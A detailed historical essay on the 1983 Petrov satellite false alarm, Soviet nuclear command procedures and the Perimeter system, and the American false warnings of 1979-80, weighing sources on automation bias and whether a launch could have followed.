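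The story became public in 1993, although English-language accounts often give 1998. Votintsev published his memoirs in a Russian military history journal that year, and a Russian newspaper ran an article about the night of the false alarm. Petrov's own account is consistent with this date. He told the BBC that he kept silent for ten years because he thought the failure shameful for the Soviet army. He said in 2015 that he would have forgotten the whole thing "like a bad dream" if Votintsev had not spoken out.

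That date also undermines PIR Center's explanation of his departure. Petrov left in the autumn of 1984, when his wife had a brain tumour and needed more care than his job allowed. The army could hardly have dismissed him then for a disclosure that Votintsev made nine years later, and PIR Center offers no evidence of an earlier leak. Petrov then worked for Kometa, the institute that had designed the warning system, which would have been an unlikely employer for a man just dismissed for revealing its secrets.

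PIR Center has better reason to doubt some of the colourful details. In one newspaper interview Petrov described a red button under a sealed metal cap, with no wires attached, while Lata insists that Serpukhov-15 never had such a button. Interviewers may have added to the confusion. Libak, for example, writes that the crew saw no missile on their monitors and, in the next sentence, that "the radar" had sent no visual confirmation. These discrepancies do not affect the central facts. Sobinov confirms that the computer reported launches and that Petrov told the next command post the report was false.

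### The inquiry and the repairs

Sobinov reached the command post after Petrov had made his report and found a group of analysts already at work. Votintsev arrived later, listened, asked about a few details and criticised nobody. Petrov remembered a visit the next morning from the commander of the missile defence forces, evidently Votintsev, who promised to recommend him for a medal.

The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, ordered an inquiry. Votintsev says Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff chaired it, while Gavrilin names Vitaly Shabanov, a deputy defence minister. Votintsev led the inquiry's work at Serpukhov-15. Gavrilin recalls in Pozdeev's collection that Votintsev chain-smoked and kept the members working for three days and nights with hardly any sleep.

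According to Gavrilin, then a colonel, the argument was about blame as well as physics. Votintsev and his officers wanted to prove that the people who had ordered and built the equipment were at fault, not the crews. The designers' representatives blamed the crews for operating it badly. Gavrilin feared that if either side won, the real cause would stay hidden and the alarm could happen again. The fault had occurred on a satellite in space, and the investigators had only some of the data it had sent down. He argued that the cause was the crossing between day and night, and proposed that engineers gather records of many such crossings and adjust the programs to allow for them. Votintsev signed with great reluctance.

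This account partly supports Petrov's belief that the investigators were looking for a scapegoat, since the designers' side tried to blame the crew. But his own commander argued the opposite. When Varennikov presented the findings, Ustinov accepted them without questions and, according to Votintsev, punished nobody.

Petrov received a reprimand a few days after the alarm for failing to keep the logbook properly. The charge was minor, which suggests that nobody wanted to condemn the decision itself. He never received the promised medal. The Times of Israel suggests this was most likely because a reward would have exposed the failure of the satellites. It also reports that his commanding officer did not support him at the time. Unless this refers to the broken promise, it is hard to reconcile with Sobinov's recollection that Votintsev later praised Petrov for acting competently. Votintsev became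 a Hero of Socialist Labour in February 1984 for his services to the country's defence.

The engineers changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union also apparently began in 1984 to keep one warning satellite in geostationary orbit, above a fixed point in the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the missile fields from a very different angle than the Oko satellites on elongated orbits, so a reflection could not dazzle it and one of them at the same time. In Podvig's list of launches, the satellite that fits this description is Cosmos 1546, launched on 29 March 1984.

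Forden and colleagues point out that this backup is consistent with their theory about the clouds, but it offers only modest support. Six months is a short time to plan and build a satellite, and Podvig's list includes an early-warning satellite that the Soviet Union had sent to geostationary orbit in 1975, so the idea was older than the alarm. Votintsev wrote that by the mid-1980s the satellites had become the most reliable part of the warning system.

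### One officer and his colleagues

Petrov showed that a duty officer could reject a readout that the computer rated as highly reliable, even with a siren sounding and a crew close to panic, but not how many others would have done the same. The outcome was nine times as likely if nine in ten officers would have called the alarm false as it was if only one in ten would have. The night is therefore some evidence against the idea that almost every officer would have accepted the computer's warning, but only if Petrov was a typical duty officer.

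Petrov was not a regular duty officer. He knew the system's programs from his usual job and was only filling in at the desk. Before the alarm, he had noticed the line between day and night and understood why it might matter. A regular duty officer with the same courage might have had less reason to doubt the computer. The case is better evidence that people who know how a computer works can question its warnings than that most officers would do so.

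Petrov believed that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. The contrast between him and them may be overdrawn, as he had himself graduated from a military academy of aviation engineering in Kiev in 1972. Sobinov's account also weakens the contrast, because if the instructions allowed a duty officer to report a false alarm, an obedient officer could have done so too. But Podvig, who generally plays down the danger of that night, told Korducki that Petrov's decision took "courage and guts" in such a rigid hierarchy.

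The decision is also easy to judge by its outcome. At odds of 50-50, the same reasoning would have failed half the time, and if the missiles had been real, Petrov would be the standard example of an officer who trusted his machine too little. Officers like him are probably also overrepresented in the public record. If a duty officer had confirmed the alarm and the next command post had caught the mistake, he might never have become known outside the Soviet army. Petrov mentioned that crews practised on simulated attacks. The results of those exercises would be better evidence about his colleagues than one real night, especially if the instructors ever included a false alarm without telling the crew.

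## Whether a Soviet launch could have followed

Nobody at Serpukhov-15 could fire a missile. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, officers at three higher command posts and then the country's leaders would still have had to believe it. The leaders would also have had to give two separate orders before any missile left its silo. Analysts disagree about how likely a launch was, mainly because they disagree about whether Soviet leaders meant to fire on a warning or to wait for explosions.

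### From the satellite centre to the leadership

Serpukhov-15 was the command centre of one division of the Third Early-Warning Army, and other divisions of the same army ran the radars. In his 2025 paper, Podvig traces the route a warning took from Serpukhov-15. The army's command post forwarded it, with an assessment, to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which were then a separate branch of the Soviet military. That centre informed the central command post of the General Staff, whose officers had the authority to start the procedure for a nuclear strike.

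It is unclear how much the officers along this route screened alarms before passing them on. Podvig thinks they may have had to confirm an alarm before the General Staff received it, or that the most serious alarms may have gone straight to the top, with assessments following. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, says that above a certain number of signs of attack, the signal might go to the highest levels automatically, while duty officers at the command posts used satellite images and any other information they had to judge whether it was credible. The chapter does not say whether five missiles would have been enough to trigger this. Podvig believes the September alarm did reach the General Staff, and adds that alarms arrived there with some regularity.

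In *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019), who served in the Soviet air force, writes that the threat level rose automatically, but the operator reported each warning on a separate channel and could urge his superiors to block it as an error. He also writes that the designers later removed Oko's visual channel, arguing that highly qualified people had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and his emotions could sway him. Ryabikhin does not date the change. If it came after September 1983, the designers removed the check that had provided the strongest evidence against the computer's warning that night.

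A duty officer at the General Staff who accepted a warning would have set up a conference call on a secure network called Kavkaz. Podvig believes the call had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who in September 1983 were Andropov, Ustinov and Nikolai Ogarkov. He says no outsider has reliable information about who was required, though he is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. According to the 2001 chapter, terminals called Krokus showed senior officers the size of the attack and where the warheads would land, so they too would have been judging a readout, and from much further away than Petrov.

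These are descriptions of the finished system, parts of which probably did not exist in 1983. The best-known part, a "nuclear briefcase" called the Cheget that connects a leader to the command network, apparently went on duty only around 1985. The dates of the Kavkaz network and the Krokus terminals are less certain. The leaders were probably away from their offices at night, and without the briefcases it would have taken longer to bring them into a decision. That would have made a launch within minutes harder to arrange.

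### What the preliminary command allowed

In peacetime, the Soviet command network was physically unable to carry a launch order to the missiles. The leaders first had to issue the preliminary command, which connected the network's links so that an order and its codes could pass through. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), Podvig suggests that the command also released some safety locks. The General Staff could probably raise the forces' readiness during a crisis, but it could not send this command by itself. According to Ryabikhin, permission to use nuclear weapons in the present Russian system takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two of the three briefcases.

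After the preliminary command, missile crews still had to wait for a separate order to launch. Podvig therefore thinks the leaders would not have needed overwhelming evidence to issue the preliminary command. If a warning was doubtful, they could ready the forces and postpone the irreversible decision to launch. But the command also removed the physical barrier to a launch and gave a reserve command post permission to fire under certain conditions if the leaders were dead.

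According to the 2001 chapter, even after the preliminary command, the supreme commander could send the launch order only once the warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. The radars could produce this signal by confirming a satellite detection or, under stricter criteria, on their own, but the satellites apparently could not produce it without the radars. On 26 September 1983 there were no missiles for the radars to find, so even in this account, which treats launch on warning as the main Soviet option, the false alarm should not have led to a launch.

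If the leaders decided to strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister could bypass that barrier by ordering the central command post to generate the signal by hand. The chapter explains this arrangement as a way to stop the supreme commander from starting a war alone, but it would not have prevented a launch if fear had led both men to agree to one.

### Why some analysts feared a launch

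Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a specialist in nuclear command and studied the Soviet system closely, held that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only minutes to decide. Blair and the 2001 chapter are not independent sources, because the chapter takes much of its description of Soviet command from his book *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* (1995). The chapter calls the book the most complete account then available in the open literature.

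This fear does not depend on the leaders being reckless. Podvig wrote in his 2006 article that launch on warning requires procedures that favour a quick response, and that both superpowers had apparently accepted the risk. If every command post below Andropov had endorsed a warning before it reached him, he would have had few grounds for doubting it.

Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who had known Andropov, worried instead that Andropov distrusted the Americans so deeply that the Soviet Union might have struck first. A false alarm could have made this more likely by adding to the leaders' suspicion, even if they had recognized it as false within the hour. Podvig counters that the Soviet Union had neither a plan nor the means for a first strike against American strategic forces. But this holds only if Andropov would have judged the prospects of such a strike calmly, which Kalugin doubted.

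In a case study of the night, the London research institute Chatham House writes that the alarm could "very easily" have ended in nuclear war, because Soviet leaders' fear of a surprise attack made a warning more credible than in calmer years. But it also accepts that the Soviet posture was probably launch under attack, and elsewhere it identifies the preliminary command as the step that Petrov's report may have prevented. These claims are consistent only if the leaders would have abandoned that posture under pressure.

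Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general who spent his career on Soviet missile forces, also gives this side some support. He lists launch on warning among the types of strike that emerged from the Cold War confrontation. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urges the Russian and American presidents to give up the option and stop holding exercises for it, which implies that both militaries were still practising it. That is evidence about 2015, and exercises show only that a force is able to launch on warning, so leaders might still have declined to do it.

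### Why Podvig thinks they would have waited

In a 2022 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig argues that the usual story of Petrov saving the world wrongly assumes the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning posture. He thinks people assume this because the American system works that way.

He traces the Soviet posture to a dispute in the late 1960s, when rival missile design bureaus wanted different weapons and justified them with different strategies. Insiders called it the "small civil war". The government set up a commission, which considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of retaliation after impact. This was reasonable at the time because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Enough weapons would survive to retaliate, provided the order to fire could still reach them.

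Soviet planners also set modest goals for a retaliatory strike. Podvig cites a document in which the military assumed that only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Soviet leaders considered that sufficient, they had little reason to launch everything before American warheads arrived.

Geography also made launch on warning difficult. Without radars far forward, Soviet leaders who waited for a second sensor to confirm an attack would have had almost no time left to launch. Their alternative was to risk the country on the satellites alone, which their own officers distrusted.

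Podvig's most direct evidence comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s and took part in many decisions about strategic weapons. Khromov wrote corrections by hand on the Russian edition of Podvig's book. In one, he wrote that the leaders would use the time between the first warning and the first impact to decide on a response and prepare it, but could give the order to fire only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

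Khromov also corrected the book's terms. Soviet officers called retaliation after impact *otvetnyy udar*, launch on warning *vstrechnyy udar*, and launch under attack *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*. Western writers have often translated the last term as launch on warning, so some of the evidence for a Soviet launch-on-warning policy may come from a mistranslation. Podvig admits that American debates heavily influenced the wording of his own book. Dvorkin's list may have the same problem, since it includes a first strike, launch on warning and retaliation but doesn't list launch under attack separately.

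By 1983 the Soviet Union was spending heavily to move towards launch under attack. Engineers hardened the new R-36M2 missile to fly through the cloud of a nuclear explosion, and Khromov said the hardening programme cost as much as building the hardened silos of the early 1970s. This is good evidence for Podvig's view, because a country that expected to fire before anything exploded would have needed such a missile much less.

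Khromov also told Podvig that the leaders might not have retaliated even for a single missile or nuclear explosion, because they could have taken it for an accident. On this view, if everyone above Petrov had believed the computer on 26 September, the leaders would have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions, and none would have occurred.

### Testing the two views

At least one similar Soviet alarm got past the officers lower down, and it offers the best test of whether a launch could have followed. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show an important visiting party official how it worked, without telling his superiors. The exercise data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command post, including the General Staff's. The army's command post called it off about seven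 minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a radar system mistook the path of an American missile, which the crews used for calibration, for a real attack. Podvig reports that neither alarm started the launch procedure.

If the General Staff had been ready to act on warning alone, it would have had to start by seven minutes before impact, so the 1978 alarm is fairly strong evidence for Podvig's view. It does not settle what would have happened in 1983, because in 1978 the supposed attacker was China, relations with the United States were calmer, and the officers may have suspected an exercise.

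A leader has claimed to have used the briefcase only once, after the Cold War. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket from Norway, and the next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his Cheget to talk to the military leadership. Podvig doubts this claim. No disinterested source has confirmed that the terminals were switched on the day the rocket was detected, and there is some evidence that aides showed Yeltsin the following day how the briefcase worked. Nobody has suggested that he issued the preliminary command.

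American intelligence reveals more about Soviet fears than about Soviet procedure. A declassified 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. This supports Blair's and Kalugin's picture of an anxious leadership, but Podvig would also expect the Soviet Union to respond by preparing its forces.

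Podvig's case also has weaknesses. It depends heavily on Khromov, who worked on weapons programmes and was not an officer at a command post. Podvig trusts him partly because nothing he said has conflicted with the Soviet documents Podvig has read. The Soviet government never described its procedures to the Americans, and according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), neither it nor the Russian government has explicitly said that it would wait until after an attack to launch. Podvig acknowledges that the equipment made launch on warning technically possible. Asked whether a general secretary could have ignored the procedure and demanded an immediate launch, he replied that everybody would have had to go through the same steps.

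In 2022 he wrote that someone higher up would certainly have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he wrote only that this was likely. He also conceded in the 2022 post that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack or kept silent.

Blair and Podvig are partly answering different questions. Podvig describes how the designers meant the system to work, while Blair predicts how a few elderly leaders would behave when told they had minutes to live. Records of how Soviet leaders performed in command exercises would help show whether they were likely to use the system as designed, but those records are closed, as are the General Staff's instructions and its log for that night. On the evidence available, a launch as a direct result of the September alarm seems very unlikely. It would have required at least two leaders to agree to depart from their plan and act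 without radar confirmation.

A preliminary command is easier to imagine, but it would also have been risky. According to the 2001 chapter, putting nuclear forces on high alert can look like preparation for an attack. If the Americans had noticed Soviet forces getting ready that night for no apparent reason, they might have raised their own alert, and Soviet officers could then have taken this real activity as confirmation of the false warning. Most of the danger was probably in this kind of escalation, which neither Blair's argument nor Podvig's directly addresses.

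### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

If the Soviet Union waited for nuclear explosions before launching, the first ones might kill its leaders. Soviet designers therefore built reserve command posts and several ways of sending a launch order, including a system called Perimeter. Its command rockets would broadcast the order for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields, and missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

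Western writers usually call Perimeter the "Dead Hand". In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) says this is not quite correct and uses the name for the general Soviet approach to nuclear command.

The leaders had to give permission in advance, most likely as part of the preliminary command. After that, the reserve post could order a launch only if it had lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff's central command post, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The historian David Hoffman, quoted by Warrior Maven, describes duty officers sheltering in hardened concrete globes deep underground. They could launch the command rockets if all the conditions were met.

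It is not publicly known whether these officers could refuse. Under the original plan, the launch would have been automatic unless somebody sent an order to stop within a set time. According to the 2001 chapter, the people who decided on deployment saw that somebody might be unable to stop the program, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed that version. Podvig found that officials in the 1980s discussed another automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis after notifying the enemy, but too few leaders supported it. Accounts also disagree about whether the system included the sensors. The blog russiandefpolicy notes that some accounts say the designers considered them but never included them.

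Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who expects to die in the first few minutes of an attack, and fears that nobody will then be able to retaliate, has a strong reason to act on a warning while he can. If others could still retaliate after his death, he can doubt the computer and wait to see whether the warning is real.

This is a good argument, but it does not apply to the September alarm if Perimeter entered service in 1986, as Ryabikhin writes, citing the Russian defence ministry. In 1983 the leaders would have had to rely on whatever reserve posts and channels already existed.

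Perimeter could also fail because a broken communications link looks the same from a bunker whether a bomb or a technical fault has caused it, and one accidental nuclear explosion might trigger the sensors. An officer in the bunker would have been in a worse position than Petrov, who could telephone his superiors and had other people above him who might catch a mistake. He would by definition have been cut off from his superiors, and the equipment would have indicated that they were dead. Automation bias would be especially dangerous there, because nobody would be left to correct him.

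Most of these failures could matter only after the leaders had given permission in advance, so they were mainly a danger in a crisis. Perimeter therefore probably reduced the risk that leaders would act on a false alarm, while adding a smaller risk lower in the chain of command. The size of that added risk depends on the sensors and on the crew's freedom to refuse, which are the least documented parts of the system.

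Russia has kept the system. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026) used procurement records to describe a large secret building programme at a command centre inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Podvig agrees that Russia has significantly upgraded the centre, but he rejects the word "reactivated" because nobody had ever switched the system off. He sees no sign that the basic principles of Russian command have changed.

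### Automated retaliation as a threat

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to guarantee retaliation, but a government might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent into backing down. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether this could work. They reason that a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, and that this would not stop a computer from launching.

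The researchers asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sent missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. In one version Vladimir Putin would decide whether to fire, and in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. They ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in 2023, on about 1,060 more in 2024 with milder wording, and on 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

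In the first experiment, people put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic. They also thought an accidental launch was more likely. The members of parliament found the automated and human-controlled threats equally believable, but they were about nine points less willing to support the NATO attack when a computer controlled the launch. The findings are not entirely consistent, but they all suggest that automation makes a threat somewhat more effective.

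Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that this may tempt governments to build such systems, which they consider incredibly dangerous. The risks they name include malfunction, hacking, automation bias, and computers that act too fast for anyone to correct them. Their experiment has limited bearing on Perimeter because it told all participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have used the system to make a threat more believable.

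## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American officers faced the same problem several years before Petrov did, and they had better sensors to check their computers against. In November 1979 and June 1980, screens in American command posts showed a Soviet missile attack while the satellites and radars showed nothing. Officers doubted the screens almost at once, but they still launched aircraft in November and had bomber crews start their engines in June. These alarms are far better documented than the Soviet ones. The records include timelines, secret memoranda to President Jimmy Carter and a Senate investigation, so historians can follow what people did after they stopped believing the screens.

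### Four command posts and three kinds of conference

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes four command posts that shared the work of warning. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, assessed the data from every sensor. It sent its results to the other three: Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, whose bomber crews waited on alert; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

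All four posts also received raw data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The other radars, including those that would track missiles coming over the Arctic, sent data only to NORAD. An officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore compare NORAD's readout with the raw data and see for himself if the readout showed submarine-launched missiles that the sensors had not detected.

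When anything ambiguous appeared, the duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. The lowest-level call was the Missile Display Conference, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and allowed first steps to protect the forces. The highest level was the Missile Attack Conference, which included the president. Nobody had ever convened one.

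Conferences at the lowest level were held daily. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine ones in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, when they averaged about twelve a day. Another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) gives rounded figures of 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year, with fewer than 100 about a possible threat. Those figures fit 1979 but are too low for 1980.

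Every routine conference followed either a physical event that a sensor had picked up or a change in the sensors' set-up. Computers and communications equipment could also produce false reports with no outside cause. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980. The crews therefore had constant practice at judging odd sensor signals but very little at dealing with false attack reports generated by their own equipment.

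Hart and Goldwater list four Threat Assessment Conferences for 1979 and 1980. Two followed misreadings of real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar registered a spent rocket falling out of orbit as a launch, and on 15 March 1980 one of four Soviet training missiles seemed at first to be heading for North America. The other two, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, followed false warnings from NORAD's own computers.

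### Exercise data in the live system

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's warning display. The computers automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. National Security Archive researchers put the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had written for Carter. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was fictional, and they correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference. Within sixty seconds, officers there and at Strategic Air Command had noticed discrepancies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The radars and satellites were working normally, but the radars had detected no missiles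 and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives different times, three minutes for the test data and eight minutes before NORAD stated that it was confident no attack was under way. The difference may be that Brown timed the conference's own conclusion and the Foundation timed NORAD's formal statement.

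In those few minutes, ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted airliner from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, took off without him. Brown told Carter that "mistakes were made" and that officers were revising the rules for launching such aircraft. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable to the NATO allies, blamed the fighters' take-off on an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that there had been no earlier alert.

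Accounts conflict on whether any nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown wrote that no commander had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any extra alert measures for nuclear forces. He had an interest in playing the episode down, but he was writing secretly to a president who could easily have checked, so his account is probably more accurate.

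Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the data came from software that engineers were using to test NORAD's new computers, and it crossed into the live display for reasons they never established. In a March 1980 letter to the Air Force, which the National Security Archive has published, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported that after a four-month inquiry investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused because of the cost.

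Brown nevertheless assured Carter that the error could not recur, because the test computer could no longer be connected without advance warning. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a new radar's computer treated a simulated missile as real on 5 March, and on 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. Staff caught both errors immediately and no forces reacted. For the second test, the organisers had briefed everyone 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open throughout. Brown was wrong that the error could not recur, but people who knew about a test in advance could easily recognise it.

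The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The administration answered that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote to his superiors that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

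### Six seconds in May, half an hour in June

The next fault appeared on 28 May 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles and another at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The numbers vanished after about six seconds, and nobody called a conference. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the cause when the fault returned six days later.

Podvig reconstructed the alarm of 3 June from several declassified accounts, which disagree on some points. The times below are early morning, Washington time.

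| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | Strategic Air Command sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | Strategic Air Command's display cleared | NORAD reported "all clear"; crews shut down engines but stayed on board |
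| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer called a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
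| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD gave its formal "no" |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ended, then Strategic Air Command's alert |

The first telephone call to NORAD appears only in Hart and Goldwater's report. If that call took place, NORAD told the other posts four times in half an hour that there was no attack.

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They had three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's screen also showed 220 missiles as having already struck the country, so the absence of explosions was arguably a fourth reason to doubt the data.

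In a memorandum to Carter dated 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown wrote that the sensors' signals appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers knew "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false.

NORAD's denials were of limited help because it could not see what it was transmitting. Its own screens received their data by a different route and never showed the false missiles. When Strategic Air Command telephoned, NORAD could truthfully say that the sensors had detected no missiles, but it could not explain why the caller's display, which was supposed to carry NORAD's own assessment, showed 200.

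The president's airborne command post, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, taxied into position for take-off. By then the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays, and the senior watch officer ordered the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Carter read and the National Security Archive has published. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off under the rules for a Threat Assessment Conference, although NORAD had already called the warning false. It stayed in the air for several hours.

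Robert Gates, who was on the White House staff and later directed the CIA, recounted in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because that alarm began at about the right hour, most of its false numbers consisted of twos and zeros, as 2,200 does, and Odom later wrote that he had listened to the conference call and found it "eerie".

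The fault came back on the afternoon of 6 June. NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping the error would recur so that engineers could trace its source. Engineers had also installed a program to catch the error, but the program failed, and Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's display showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020.

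Two minutes later, bomber crews were again running to their aircraft and starting their engines, while the Pentagon called a Missile Display Conference. NORAD gave its formal "no" about ninety seconds after that, according to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper by a NORAD officer. The conference ended half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written the same day, confirms that nobody called a Threat Assessment Conference this time and that the president's aircraft did not move.

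### A 46-cent chip and a message full of zeros

Investigators traced the June alarms to a 46-cent integrated circuit. The circuit was part of a device that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. The computers that analysed the sensor data were working properly.

NORAD sent these test messages continuously so that every post could check that its line was open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so "000" might become "002" or "200", and the receiving post would see a correctly formatted report of an attack. Which posts received altered messages and which digits changed also varied at random, so the screens disagreed.

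Podvig points out that a stray 2 does not explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the 6 on 6 June. In the usual binary codes for digits, changing 0 to 2 takes one wrong bit, while changing 0 to 6 or 9 takes two. A chip that usually corrupted one bit and occasionally two could therefore have produced all of these numbers, though no published investigation confirms this.

The diagnosis of a faulty chip was not quite certain. Several laboratories examined the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The error had returned on 6 June while the chip was still in its machine, which supports the diagnosis, but an intermittent fault is hard to trace to one component.

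The message format was arguably the bigger mistake. To check their equipment constantly, the designers had the system send an attack warning with zeros in it many times an hour, so one wrong digit in any of these messages could cause a false alarm. Chips often fail, and if the test message had contained only a note on the condition of the line, this failure would have garbled a maintenance report instead.

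### Checklists and judgement

According to Brown, the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start, yet the episode of 3 June lasted 33 minutes. Podvig attributes this to the fact that people in such posts follow checklists, and says it was too easy for the checklist to prevail over what they knew. The operators could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, yet they "put a lot of weight in that display". He argues that the Missile Display Conferences should not have taken place on either day, and he finds no reasonable explanation for the Threat Assessment Conference. It might have helped if the checklist had allowed an officer to report that he did not trust the machine and did not know why it was behaving that way. Petrov reported roughly this in 1983, without a checklist that gave him the option.

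Hart and Goldwater write instead that the duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this "way too generous", and the system's rules support him, because NORAD's commander could end the lower-level conference by judging that there was no threat. This happened on 6 June, when the conference was over within two minutes. On 3 June, NORAD assessed the warning as false one minute into the lower-level conference, but nine minutes later the Pentagon raised the call to a higher level, which caused an aircraft to take off. The duty officer may have wanted more senior people on the line because the changing numbers alarmed him. That would be understandable, but it would mean that the readout still influenced him somewhat.

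Strategic Air Command's behaviour is easier to explain because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews "upon any indication" of a missile attack. Brown noted that the command did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The duty officer was obeying a rule rather than showing automation bias when he sent crews to their aircraft against the evidence of the sensors, although his action resembled a commission error. Petrov described a similar rule at Serpukhov-15, under which the readout was enough to require action, but the American rule only required crews to start their engines.

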